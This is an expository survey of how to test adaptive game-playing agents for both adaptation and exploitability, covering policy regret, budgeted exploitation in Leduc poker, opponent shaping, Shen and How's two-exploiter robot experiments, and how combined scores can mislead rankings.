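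The learner can do better if the opponent remembers only a limited number of recent rounds. Arora and colleagues have the learner hold each choice for a block of rounds and learn from the average result, which gives the opponent time to settle into its response. If ordinary regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, policy regret then grows like the number of rounds to the two-thirds power. Learning is slower, but average policy regret per round still goes to zero.

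Comparing the agent only with constant moves can also hide how much more it could have won. Suppose an opponent always copies the agent's last move. Uniform play and repeating one move both average 0 against it, but an agent that cycles through Rock, Paper and Scissors wins every round after the first. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows the comparison strategy to respond to history and change over time. The paper also proves that keeping this stronger kind of regret low requires limits on both players' memories and on how much the comparison strategy changes.

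In one example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary regret counts good play as a mistake. Two players who cooperate first and then copy each other earn 0.6 a round, compared with 0.2 if both always defect. Their ordinary regret still grows every round because defecting would have earned more against an opponent who kept cooperating, even though the actual opponent would have retaliated.

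The safety guarantee still holds in a zero-sum game despite these problems. An equilibrium strategy earns at least the game value against any sequence of moves, so an agent with low ordinary regret can't fall far below that value, however its opponent reacts. But ordinary regret may not show how much more the agent could have won.

Measuring ordinary regret and policy regret also requires different data. A tester can calculate ordinary regret in rock-paper-scissors from the record of a match, but for policy regret the opponent has to play again against each comparison strategy. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) assumes an opponent whose policy depends on the agent's last m policies. If the tester can replay such an opponent, each comparison strategy has to play m episodes in a row before the opponent's response settles.

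### Checking each policy before using it

Li and Huang take a more direct approach, in which the agent calculates the exact exploitability of each new strategy before playing it and rejects any strategy above a fixed budget. They tested it mainly in Leduc poker, with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand. The worst possible exploitability in their version of the game is about 6.1.

The agent begins with a near-equilibrium strategy and updates it between hands:

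1. It counts the opponent's actions in 12 groups of similar situations, such as holding a pair and facing a raise.
2. It puts a confidence interval around the frequency of each action. The intervals remain valid however often the agent checks them, and the chance of any false alarm against a fixed opponent during the match is at most 5%, under some assumptions about how the agent groups situations and infers hidden cards.
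3. It treats an action as a weakness only if the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. Its model of the opponent then uses the end of the interval closest to equilibrium, so it assumes the smallest deviation that fits the data.
4. It calculates a restricted response, a type of counter-strategy that poker researchers introduced in 2007. The calculation assumes that at each decision the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays freely against the agent.
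5. It calculates the exploitability of the complete strategy. If this is within the budget, the agent may play the strategy and try a higher p. If not, it tries a lower p, down to zero, which means equilibrium play.

In an 800-hand match, the agent does this at six checkpoints and raises p by at most two steps at each. The restricted response is valuable because a little caution can remove most of the risk. Against one opponent that called too often, a response with p = 0.5 achieved 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability.

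The guarantee follows from the definition of exploitability. If the strategy for the next hand has exploitability B, no opponent can win, on average, more than B above the opponent's own game value in that hand. The agent's expected score is therefore at least its own game value minus B, and B is never above 0.15. This holds even if the opponent knows the agent's strategy and everything in its memory. An inaccurate model can reduce the agent's gain, but the bound still holds because the exploitability calculation does not use the model.

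The decoy problem therefore does not arise. The agent still changes its policy in response to the opponent, but each policy it can reach has already passed the check. The protection is weaker than Hedge's in one respect, because the permitted loss grows with every hand and could in principle reach 120 chips over 800 hands.

Li and Huang compared six methods on 24 fixed opponents. Twelve of the opponents had one or two isolated blunders, and the other twelve made small mistakes across many situations. Each method played ten 800-hand matches against each opponent. The gain in the table is the average per hand over the last fifth of the match, relative to the game value.

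| Method | Gain | Opponents it exploited | Opponents it lost to overall | Highest exploitability reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not reported |
| Best response, with the opponent's strategy known | 1.169 | 24 | 0 | 6.11 |
| Wait for proof of profit, then play a best response to the model | 0.034 | 11 | 3 | Not calculated |
| Best response to the model in half of hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 13 | 0 | 2.04 |
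| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 13 | 0 | 0.150 |

Playing a best response in half of hands earned only 0.018 more than Li and Huang's method but was almost 14 times as exploitable. A tester who measured only gain would have ranked it first. A best response can be extremely exploitable even when the model is close to equilibrium, and playing it half the time removes only about half of that exploitability.

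The comparison with the fixed restricted response is much closer. That method earned slightly less and also stayed under the budget of 0.15, but nothing in its design ensured that it would stay under. On a smaller set of six opponents, a fixed p of 0.7 reached 0.248, 65% over the budget.

Li and Huang's method captured only 18% of the gain available to a player who knew each opponent's strategy, partly because it had too few observations. The agent needs roughly 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, but it gets only 40 to 155 for each group of situations in an 800-hand match. Staying within budget also doesn't guarantee a profit. In 5,000-hand matches, the method lost slightly to two opponents, by about 0.002 chips a hand.

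### Three opponents that adapt

The 24 opponents stayed fixed, so matches against them could not show what happens when an opponent takes advantage of the agent's learning. Li and Huang therefore ran three more tests, each with five matches of 800 hands. For comparison, they ran the same tests on a version of the agent with no budget, which could play a full best response to its model.

In the first test, the opponent recalculated an exact best response whenever the agent changed its strategy. The agent without a budget lost 1.79 chips a hand. With the budget, the average loss was about 0.014, and the worst expected loss in any hand was 0.063.

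The second opponent showed the agent a large weakness as a decoy, waited for the agent to adapt, and then switched to a best response. Without a budget, the agent lost 1.25 chips a hand over the match, and as much as 3.24 in a single hand. With the budget, it lost 0.009.

The third opponent played an equilibrium strategy for 400 hands and then began to make large mistakes. The first 400 hands diluted the evidence of these mistakes, so the agent was slow to detect them and kept playing its own equilibrium strategy. This was safe but gained nothing from the mistakes. The test is more informative about slow adaptation than about safety, because an adversary cannot exploit an agent that never leaves equilibrium.

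The agent stayed within the bound on every audited hand in all three tests. The highest exploitability it reached was 0.069, less than half its budget. Similar audits in Liar's Dice and a larger version of Leduc brought the total to 36,000 hands without a violation. In the larger Leduc game, the version without a budget lost 0.236 and 0.714 chips a hand in two matched tests, while the budgeted version lost 0.003 and 0.007.

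The audit allowed a tolerance of 0.005 chips a hand for errors in the equilibrium calculation. It is mainly useful for checking the software. The bound is a mathematical result, so a violation would have meant the program was calculating the wrong quantity or playing a different strategy from the one it had checked.

### Why exact checks need small games

The agent must find a best response to every strategy it considers. In Leduc, this takes about 3 milliseconds, and calculating the restricted response takes another 6.6 seconds. Davis and colleagues reported that a best response took 76 processor-days in two-player limit Texas hold'em. At that rate, six checkpoints with one candidate strategy each would take 456 processor-days for an 800-hand match, not counting the time to calculate the strategies.

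A trained exploiter can't simply replace the exact calculation, because a budget check needs an upper bound on exploitability and the exploiter's winnings give only a lower bound. If the exploiter wins 0.10 chips a hand from a strategy whose true exploitability is 2, the agent would approve that strategy even though its exploitability is more than 13 times the budget. Li and Huang leave reliable approximate checks for larger games to future work.

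In a large game, the tester can still train an adversary against the complete learning rule, and a successful attack would demonstrate a loss the agent can suffer.

### Opponents that steer the learner

An adversary facing a learning agent may choose a move for its effect on what the agent learns rather than for its immediate payoff. Researchers call this opponent shaping. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested it with two copies of gemma-2-2b, a small language model.

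One copy was an ordinary learner that updated after every 20-round episode, treating its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. The other, the shaper, updated only after each trial of five episodes and learned to maximise its total reward over the trial. The shaper also saw a count of the results so far. It could therefore learn that a sacrifice in one episode would change the learner's behaviour in the next.

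In matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, two ordinary learners each averaged close to zero. Against a shaper, an ordinary learner averaged −0.99 a round and the shaper 0.99. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners settled on mutual defection and earned 1 each. The shaper earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. Giving an ordinary learner the extra information about past results did not by itself produce this effect.

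The matching pennies result shows how little protection an ordinary learning algorithm may offer. Hedge, choosing between two moves, would lose at most 0.037 a round on average over 1,000 rounds. It is unclear from the final score how much of the shaper's success came from steering, because Garcia Segura and colleagues measured that score after training, when an exploiter trained in the usual way might also have beaten the learner's final policy. The experiments also used only one small model and games with two moves per player.

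Outside zero-sum games, steering is a more serious problem because even a no-regret guarantee may not prevent it. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) shows that, in some games where the learner has three or more moves, an opponent can earn more per round on average by steering Hedge or a similar rule than by committing to one strategy and letting the learner respond. This advantage lasts however long the match is. In constant-sum games, which include zero-sum games, the opponent has no such lasting advantage.

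The best way to steer a learner can also be hard to compute. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method finds it for games in general. A tester's failure to find a good steering strategy therefore doesn't show that none exists.

### Adapting without rewarding a bully

In games that are not zero-sum, an agent that adapts to its opponents can encourage them to exploit it, as the bully did in the earlier Chicken example. In *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, DiGiovanni and Tewari design an algorithm, LAFF, that adapts to several classes of opponent but is meant to make such bullying unprofitable.

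The target depends on the opponent's class. Against an opponent that follows a fixed rule based on recent rounds, the target is the best response's average payoff. Against an opponent that learns to respond to the agent, it is what the agent can earn by leading the opponent to a favourable or fair agreement. Against an arbitrary adversary, it is the security value. LAFF starts with the sub-strategy that could earn the most and moves to the next if its average payoff falls too far below the target.

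If the opponent appears to be a bully, LAFF switches to enforcing a fair agreement. In Chicken, under this agreement, the players would take turns yielding and average 0.625 each. If the opponent still refuses to yield, LAFF continues to yield only half the time. The bully then averages 0.5, less than it would get by cooperating.

Because of this deterrent, LAFF averages only 0.125 against the stubborn bully, half of what it could guarantee by always yielding. Discouraging exploitation can therefore require the agent to accept less than its security value, so deterrence and security need separate tests.

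DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with high probability, LAFF's shortfall from its targets grows no faster than roughly the two-thirds power of the number of rounds. They also prove that a bully falls short of the fair payoff by an amount proportional to the length of the match. Both results require that the players know the payoffs, and the deterrent works only if the agent can enforce a fair agreement. The first guarantee excludes bullies and some adversaries that would earn more than the fair payoff when the agent plays for its security value. Without those exclusions, the agent would have to both accommodate and punish the same opponent.

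### A test schedule

A practical test of a learning rule needs measurements before, during and after adaptation. Before the test, the tester should set the match length, decide which loss matters, and save a copy of the agent's complete starting state, including its memory.

| Stage | State of the agent | Opponent | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Starting policy, frozen | Exact best response, or the strongest of several exploiters | Exploitability, or a lower bound |
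| During | Free to adapt, restored to its starting state for every match | Scripted decoys and an adversary trained over whole matches | Total loss from the first round, and the largest fall from any earlier point |
| After | Policies saved after matches with different held-out opponents, frozen | A new best response or exploiter for each policy | Exploitability of each policy |

The adversary in the middle stage needs to learn over many matches. After each match, the tester restores the agent but lets the adversary keep what it has learned, so that the adversary can discover how early moves affect later ones. Similarly, Shen and How trained a second exploiter against an agent that was still adapting.

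The adversary's reward should be its total points over the whole match. Many reinforcement learning algorithms discount later rewards, often by 1% a step, which can make a profitable decoy appear unprofitable. In the 302-round example, the opponent gives up 100 points and then wins 202. With a 1% discount per round, the sacrifice counts as about 63 points and the later winnings as about 32, so the adversary would learn to avoid the decoy.

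Even without a discount, a trained adversary may never try 100 losing moves in a row. The tester should therefore add scripted decoys of several lengths, including some that begin just after the agent's policy changes. The tester should also include the opponent that starts with equilibrium play and deviates later, to check whether a long, uneventful history makes the agent slow to react.

In the final stage, the saved policies should come from matches with weak, strong and deceptive opponents, since an agent's exploitability can depend on whom it has just played. If the agent will keep learning after deployment, the tester should also repeat the middle stage starting from these saved policies. An adversary that arrives late can then exploit everything the agent has learned, and the tester can count the adversary's winnings from the round when it arrives.

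## A complete test with two trained exploiters

In 2022, Shen and How measured adaptation and safety in one experiment, using one exploiter that stayed fixed and another that kept learning. Their agents controlled simulated robots, and nobody can calculate an exact best response in that setting, so both measurements relied on trained opponents. Later researchers have improved parts of the design, but it is still a useful example because it covers the whole process, from training the agent to scoring it.

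The experiment used two bodies from the MuJoCo physics simulator: a swimmer made of linked segments and a four-legged ant. The agent and its opponent controlled different joints of the same body. The agent earned reward when the body moved forward, and the opponent earned reward when the body moved backward, which made the game zero-sum. Both could observe the position and velocity of every body part. An episode lasted 500 steps.

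### The protocol

The test had six stages:

1. Train five policies for the agent and five for the opponent. Each episode pairs one policy from each side at random, and both learn from the result. Each group of five is called an ensemble. Facing several opponents makes it harder for a policy to specialise in beating one of them.
2. At the same time, train the first exploiter against the agent's ensemble. The agent never learns from these games. This stage and the previous one run together for 10,000 episodes.
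3. Freeze both ensembles and keep training the first exploiter, for another 5,000 episodes on the swimmer or 2,000 on the ant.
4. Freeze the first exploiter, and record 10 episodes (5,000 steps) of play between it and the agent.
5. Copy the first exploiter to create the second.
6. Let the agent adapt to the first exploiter, using only the recording. Meanwhile, train the second exploiter against the agent as it changes. The two take turns, one training step each, until their average rewards settle.

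During the last stage, Shen and How tracked each exploiter's reward against the agent. The first exploiter's reward measures adaptation because that exploiter no longer changes, so a fall in its reward must come from changes in the agent. The second exploiter's reward measures safety.

To adapt, the agent builds a model of the first exploiter from the recording and practises against that model in the simulator, without playing the real exploiter again. The reward curves run to 20 million steps for the swimmer and 35 million for the ant, which is thousands of times the length of the recording. The experiment therefore shows how well an agent can prepare between matches from a short recording of its opponent, but not how quickly it would adjust during a match.

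### How the agent models its opponent

The model is a single policy that stands in for the first exploiter. Shen and How train it to minimise

loss = D + λ₁ × I − λ₂ × R

- D is the model's distance from the opponent's ensemble. A second neural network learns to tell the model's actions from the ensemble's, and D is low when it cannot.
- I is the imitation loss. It is low when the model gives a high probability to the actions that the first exploiter took in the recording.
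- R is the model's average reward against the agent's current policies. Subtracting it trains the model to beat the agent.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ control how much imitation and reward matter.

The first two terms come from a Bayesian argument, in which the agent starts with a belief about its opponent and updates it with evidence. Shen and How argue that an agent with no evidence should prepare for an equilibrium opponent, because that makes it least exploitable. They can't compute an equilibrium for a robot, so they use the ensemble as an approximation. The reward term isn't part of this argument, and they added it because it could make a large difference against the exploiter that keeps learning.

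Rock-paper-scissors shows why staying close to an ensemble may not be enough. Suppose the recording shows an opponent that always plays Rock, and the ensemble as a whole plays each move equally often. A model halfway between them plays Rock two thirds of the time and each other move one sixth of the time. Always playing Paper is still the best response to this model, and it has the highest possible exploitability. With the reward term, the model would play more Scissors as the agent moved towards Paper, which would push the agent back towards a mixture. Restricted responses get their safety in a similar way.

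In *Converging to Unexploitable Policies in Continuous Control Adversarial Games*, Goldstein and Brown (2022) used a related idea to train agents from the start. They took an older method based on fictitious play and added an opponent that adapts to the agent. In two small games and two simulated robot contests, their agents reached lower exploitability faster than agents trained with the older method.

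Shen and How ran an ablation, removing one term at a time to find out what each contributes. Without the ensemble term, nothing keeps the model's play sensible in situations the recording doesn't cover. Without the imitation term, the agent learns nothing about the first exploiter. Without the reward term, the model is no longer trained to find weaknesses in the agent.

They also trained two reference agents. The oracle agent practised directly against the first exploiter, which would be impossible against a real opponent whose policy is unknown. The ensemble-trained agent practised against the opponent's ensemble and received no information about the first exploiter. The ensemble-trained agent is a good baseline for adaptation because it also gets extra practice, so any advantage over it is less likely to come from extra practice alone.

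### What the two exploiters earned

Shen and How summarised each reward curve by the area under it, then scaled the areas using the two reference agents. Let F be the area for the first exploiter and S the area for the second. Their scores for the reference agents imply these formulas:

adaptation = (F against the ensemble-trained agent − F) / (F against the ensemble-trained agent − F against the oracle agent)

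safety = (S against the oracle agent − S) / (S against the oracle agent − S against the ensemble-trained agent)

Suppose the first exploiter's area is 100 against the ensemble-trained agent and 40 against the oracle agent. An agent that limits that area to 70 closes half the gap, so it scores 0.5 for adaptation. A safety score of 1 means the second exploiter earned as little as it did against the ensemble-trained agent, and 0 means it earned as much as it did against the oracle agent. Scores can be negative or above 1.

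The table gives the published scores. Shen and How use the name robustness for what the table calls safety.

| Agent | Swimmer: adaptation | Swimmer: safety | Swimmer: sum | Ant: adaptation | Ant: safety | Ant: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Ensemble-trained | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Full method | 0.50 | 1.01 | 1.51 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 1.39 |
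| No ensemble term | 0.67 | −0.92 | −0.25 | 0.76 | −0.60 | 0.16 |
| No imitation term | −0.16 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| No reward term | 0.52 | 1.07 | 1.59 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

Removing the ensemble term gave the clearest result. Without it, the agent adapted better on both bodies than any other except the oracle, but was by far the least safe. A tester who had measured only adaptation would have chosen it over the full method.

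The agent trained without the ensemble term was even less safe than the oracle agent, which practised against the real exploiter. On the swimmer, the second exploiter earned more from the oracle agent than from the ensemble-trained agent, and this excess was 1.92 times as large for the agent trained without the ensemble term. On the ant, it was 1.60 times as large. This may be because a model built from ten episodes contains errors, which the agent also learns to exploit.

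A maze game in *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) shows how such errors can arise. Two players raced down corridors towards prizes of different sizes. The first to reach a prize won its value, and the other lost the same amount. In the recorded games, the opponent always went for a prize of 64, but only because the other player was heading for a distant prize of 256. A model trained purely by imitation predicted that the opponent would always go for the 64. The agent trained against this model would have won a prize of 16 if that prediction had been right, but the real opponent responded by taking a closer prize, and the agent lost 4.

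Wu and colleagues avoid this mistake by making their model copy the opponent where they have data and otherwise play to beat the agent. In the same maze, their agent took a nearby prize of 1, the best it could do. Their model combines imitation and reward, like Shen and How's version without the ensemble term. They never tested their agents against an adversary that kept learning, so it is unclear whether the agents would be as unsafe as that version was.

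Removing the imitation term checks the adaptation measure. Without that term, the agent has no information about the first exploiter, so it should score about zero for adaptation. It scored −0.16 and 0.06.

Removing the reward term lowered safety from 0.79 to 0.25 on the ant but slightly improved both measures on the swimmer. Shen and How suggest that the reward term helps the model find the agent's weaknesses, so that the agent can learn to fix them. They also note that on the ant, the second exploiter beat the version without the reward term only after long training. A shorter safety test might have missed the problem.

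Shen and How conclude that the full method has the best overall score. This is true for the ant, where its sum of 1.39 is well ahead of the rest, but on the swimmer the version without the reward term has a higher sum, 1.59 against 1.51. The two reference agents each have a sum of 1.0 on both bodies because of how the scales are defined. The paper also calls the full method near-optimal on both measures, which overstates its adaptation, since it closed only 50% of the gap on the swimmer and 60% on the ant.

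### The area between the curves

Shen and How also report the area between the two exploiters' reward curves, scaled so that the oracle agent scores 1 and the ensemble-trained agent scores 0. They interpret a lower score as less sensitivity to exploitation.

| Agent | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ensemble-trained | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Full method | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| No ensemble term | 1.23 | 1.07 |
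| No imitation term | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| No reward term | 0.25 | 0.58 |

This measure counts successful adaptation against the agent. If an agent learns to beat the first exploiter, that exploiter's curve falls and the area between the curves grows, even if the second exploiter earns no more than before. Substituting the earlier formulas gives

scaled area between curves = w × adaptation + (1 − w) × (1 − safety)

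where w depends on how far apart the two reference agents are on each measure. On the swimmer, w = 0.55 reproduces all four of the other agents' scores. The full method's 0.27 therefore comes almost entirely from its adaptation score of 0.50, since its safety was slightly better than the ensemble-trained agent's. The agent without the imitation term has the lowest score of the four, but it did worse than the ensemble-trained agent against both exploiters.

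Shen and How use the area between the curves to argue that imitation made their agents slightly more exploitable, which they call an inevitable downside of adapting. The safety scores support this for the ant but suggest the opposite for the swimmer. On the swimmer, the two agents that used both imitation and the ensemble term scored 1.01 and 1.07 for safety, while the agent without imitation scored only 0.69.

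The ant's scores are also inconsistent. With w = 0.63, the formula matches the published scores for the agent without the ensemble term and the agent without the reward term. But it predicts 0.46 for the full method and 0.08 for the agent without the imitation term, while the published scores are 0.37 and 0.11. Rounding can't explain differences this large. Either the two sets of scores cover different parts of the curves or some of the ant's numbers are wrong.

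It is therefore better to report what each exploiter earned, in the original units of reward, than to subtract one from the other.

### Weaknesses in the design

The most serious weakness is that Shen and How tuned their method on the test. For each body, they tried 16 combinations of the two weights, with four values for each weight, and chose the best based on the agent's rewards against both exploiters. The chosen combination's scores are therefore probably too high, even though the first exploiter was new to the agent.

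The choice of loss weights can matter a lot. When Caen and colleagues lowered one of StratFormer's from 0.5 to 0.2 late in training, the agent's average gain dropped to 0.061 big blinds a hand, and it lost 0.283 big blinds a hand to an equilibrium opponent.

Shen and How don't report in their text or tables how many times they ran each experiment or how much the results varied. The five policies in an ensemble trained together and make up a single agent, so they don't count as five repeats. The large drop in safety without the ensemble term appeared on both bodies, so it is probably real. The swimmer's difference of 0.08 between the full method and the version without the reward term could easily be noise. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.1, estimating that difference to within 0.08 with 95% confidence would take about 12 runs of each version.

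Later tests often report this variation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes fighting-game experiments that froze each agent and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. Against one agent, the exploiters succeeded 96% of the time when the agent was on one side of the screen and 91% when it was on the other, each ±3 percentage points over three training seeds.

Each body also had only one first exploiter. Wu and colleagues tested their method on several opponents, each trained independently and none picked for its results, and the benefit varied widely. In one football scenario, their agent defended successfully more often than an agent that did not adapt, by 3 to 61 percentage points depending on the opponent. In a robot blocking game, adapting by imitation alone raised the win rate by 11 to 19 points against three opponents and lowered it by 13 points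 against the fourth. A tester who used only the fourth opponent would have concluded that this kind of adaptation does harm.

The first exploiter is also an unusual fixed opponent because it trained specifically to beat this agent. The agent starts out losing to it, so much of the measured adaptation may be recovery from a specialised attack. The result is little evidence of whether the agent could take advantage of an ordinary opponent with a bad habit.

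The areas under the curves begin at 10 million steps, and the paper does not explain why. If the step count starts when adaptation does, the scores leave out the first half of the swimmer's curve and more than a quarter of the ant's. The reason may be that the second exploiter begins as a copy of the first, so the two curves start at the same point and take time to separate. But an agent could be highly exposed during the omitted steps and still get a good safety score.

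*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and gives extra weight to the early part. It scores an agent over a "lifetime" of 100 short matches, with an update after each. The score is the mean of four averages of the agent's results, taken over the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 updates. The starting policy and the first ten updated policies receive about 44% of the total weight, although they make up only 11 of the 101 policies.

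Because the second exploiter trains at the same pace as the agent adapts, a low reward for the exploiter may mean that the agent is safe, or that the agent's policy is changing too quickly for the exploiter to learn to exploit it. Starting from a copy of the first exploiter gives the second a head start, but may also limit it to finding similar weaknesses. Training new exploiters against the final, frozen agent would help with both problems.

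### An agent that never reacts to its attacker

In this experiment, the agent adapts only to the recording of the first exploiter. The second exploiter can observe and respond to the agent's changes, but nothing it does affects what the agent learns. The safety score therefore measures how vulnerable the agent becomes to the second exploiter while adapting to the first.

This could make the agent look more or less safe than it would be in a live match. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent learns to play Paper from a recording of an opponent that always plays Rock. A second opponent that plays Scissors will then win every round, because the recording never changes. An agent that kept watching its opponent could switch to Rock. But an agent that learns from its attacker can also be misled by decoys, and the stored recording protects Shen and How's agent from them.

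An attacker that knows how a live agent learns has an advantage. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows this for a family of learning rules that includes Hedge. In zero-sum games, an opponent that knows the rule can force regret at least proportional to the larger of 1/η and ηT, where η is the learning rate and T is the number of rounds. This lower bound matches the best guarantee for these rules up to a constant factor, so a tester should not dismiss the worst-case guarantee as too pessimistic.

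Lee and colleagues test DUOS, an agent that does react. It plays repeated games in which each player chooses between two moves, and a small neural network updates its policy after each 20-round match. For the safety test, they freeze this network, which is the agent's learning rule, but let the policy keep changing. They then train a new exploiter to win as much as possible over the whole lifetime, and measure its winnings in 1,024 fresh lifetimes. The exploiter can see the agent's current policy before choosing its own for the next match.

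In matching pennies, the exploiter won 0.376 a round from the original learning rule. Lee and colleagues then trained the rule further, including against a series of other exploiters. A new exploiter won only 0.144 a round from the improved rule. The improvement appeared in all ten comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.171 to 0.292. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same training produced an improvement of only 0.029, with an interval that included zero.

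The improved rule was safer and also scored better in a matching pennies tournament, averaging 0.073 a round compared with 0.029 before. In Chicken, by contrast, a rule trained on the game itself scored higher in the tournament than one trained on the prisoner's dilemma (2.105 compared with 1.810), but its measured exploitability was also higher (0.885 compared with 0.020). It scored more partly because it gave way to opponents that never yielded, which also makes it easy to bully.

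The exploitability figures for Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma are not comparable with those for zero-sum games. Those two games have no single game value, so Lee and colleagues subtract what a player that copies its partner's last move would earn against the same rule. In matching pennies, they subtract the equilibrium strategy's winnings, which are zero, so the usual definition applies.

Lee and colleagues also found a way to check whether an agent is steering its opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, a simple learner playing against DUOS ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS mostly defected. They then replayed the lifetimes with DUOS using its final policy from the first match onwards. The learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, and DUOS's reward in the last match fell from 4.39 to 1.37 a round. The high rate of cooperation therefore depended on DUOS changing its policy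 over time. The same check would help a tester tell whether an exploiter wins by steering the agent or by using a weakness the agent already had.

### A revised protocol

The following version keeps Shen and How's two exploiters and addresses each of these weaknesses:

1. Separate tuning from testing. Train one group of agents and exploiters for choosing the weights and all other settings. Then fix the settings, and train a new group with different random seeds for the test. Give every version of the method the same amount of tuning, including the ablations.
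2. Use several fixed opponents for each agent. Include exploiters from different training runs and ordinary held-out opponents with known weaknesses. Report the result against each.
3. Keep both reference agents, and add the original agent with no further training. Report every agent's raw rewards as well as the scaled scores.
4. Count everything from the start. Include the agent's results in the recorded episodes and the whole of the adaptation stage. Report the early and final results separately, since an average can hide a dangerous period.
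5. Run the original safety test, in which the agent adapts to a recording of one opponent while another attacks it. This is the right test for an agent that prepares between matches.
6. If the agent will learn from live opponents, add a live safety test in which it learns from its attacker. Use an attacker trained over whole matches and scripted decoys, as in the earlier test schedule. If the attacker wins, replay its final policy from the start to check for steering.
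7. Freeze copies of the agent's policy from several points during adaptation and train new exploiters against each, some starting from the first exploiter and others from scratch. Retest the strongest in fresh games.
8. Repeat the whole procedure with several independently trained agents. Treat each agent as one observation, however many episodes it plays, and give confidence intervals for adaptation, safety and the differences between methods.

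This takes much more compute than the original. Running each of the six agents once on each body takes 12 adaptation runs. With five independently trained agents of each kind and four fixed opponents, it takes 240, not counting the training of the new exploiters. A tester without enough compute for this should compare fewer versions of the method, because cutting the repeats would leave the differences between versions unclear. Testing only the full method, the version without the reward term and the two reference agents on one body would take 80 runs.

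The live safety test may be impossible for agents that adapt as slowly as these. If Lee and colleagues trained their test exploiters with the same settings as their practice exploiters, each one played through at least 600,000 lifetimes of 2,000 rounds. The swimmer's adaptation curve runs to 20 million steps, so 600,000 lifetimes of that length would take about 12 trillion steps. A tester could instead let the attacker practise on only the first few updates, or run the same learning rule in a much smaller game. Either test could show that an attacker can steer the agent, but if the attacker failed, that would not show that the full-size agent is safe.

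## What is lost when the two results become one score

Shen and How add each agent's adaptation and safety scores into an overall score. The oracle agent (1 for adaptation, 0 for safety) and the ensemble-trained agent (0 for adaptation, 1 for safety) therefore both get 1.0. A reader who saw only the totals would think the two agents were equally good.

That tie is built into the scale, but adding or subtracting the two results can also produce misleading ties that are not.

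### A benchmark that subtracts one result from the other

Lanctot and colleagues turned their 43 rock-paper-scissors bots into a benchmark for learning agents. Each match lasts 1,000 rounds, and each agent gets three numbers:

- Population return is the agent's average score per match against a bot drawn at random from the 43.
- Within-population exploitability is the most that any one of the 43 bots wins from the agent per match, on average.
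- The aggregate score is the population return minus the within-population exploitability.

The table shows some of the published results. The regret-minimising learner is a no-regret algorithm that keeps a separate record for each of the nine possible results of the previous round.

| Player | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 | 284.50 |
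| Shofar | 152.01 | 16.87 | 135.14 |
| Phasenbott | 232.25 | 111.71 | 120.54 |
| Regret-minimising learner | 167.99 | 48.41 | 119.58 |
| Halbot | 212.43 | 176.23 | 36.20 |
| RandBot (uniform play) | 0.23 | 1.20 | −0.96 |

Phasenbott and the learner are less than one point apart on the aggregate score. But Phasenbott wins an average of 64 more points per match than the learner, and loses 63 more to its worst opponent than the learner does to its own. Phasenbott would be the better entry in a tournament against a mixed field like this one, but the learner would be better against an opponent able to exploit its weaknesses.

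Newer work has similar near-ties. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, had a language model write game-playing programs, each meant to beat a mixture of the earlier ones. Their best variant scored 122.1 in aggregate on the same benchmark, which they call competitive with the 126.0 of an agent that asks a language model to predict the opponent's move in every round. That is fair for the totals, but the predicting agent won 193.2 points a match and lost 67.2 to its worst opponent, while the written programs won 159.8 and lost 37.7.

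### How the weight decides the ranking

Subtracting exploitability from return gives exploitability a weight of 1. With a general weight w, the score is

score = population return − w × exploitability

At a weight of w = 1, Shofar scores about 15 points higher than Phasenbott. The two tie at w ≈ 0.85, where 152.01 − 16.87w = 232.25 − 111.71w, and Phasenbott leads at any lower weight.

The next table applies four weights to the published results and ranks all 43 bots.

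| Bot | Rank at w = 0 | Rank at w = 0.5 | Rank at w = 1 | Rank at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Phasenbott | 3 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| Halbot | 4 | 11 | 15 | 17 |
| Shofar | 11 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| RandBot | 27 | 21 | 17 | 15 |

Greenberg's first place hardly depends on the weight. It has the highest return of any bot, and only RandBot loses less to its worst opponent. RandBot would overtake it only if the weight reached about 117. The other four positions depend heavily on the weight, which the tester chose.

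A tester who wants to publish a ranking can therefore say which weights support it. On Shen and How's ant, the full method has the highest total if safety counts for between 0.51 and 2.86 times as much as adaptation. On the swimmer, the version without the reward term has the highest total if safety counts for at least 0.45 times as much. Equal weights fall well within both ranges, so the missing repeats are a bigger concern there than the choice of weight.

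### An average minus a maximum

The benchmark's two components also respond differently to the choice of opponents, because one is an average over all 43 bots and the other depends only on the worst opponent. Winning one more point per match against an ordinary bot raises the aggregate score by 1/43. Losing one point less per match to the worst opponent raises it by 1 + 1/43, which is 44 times as much and more than the same improvement against all 42 other bots combined. This holds until another bot becomes the worst opponent.

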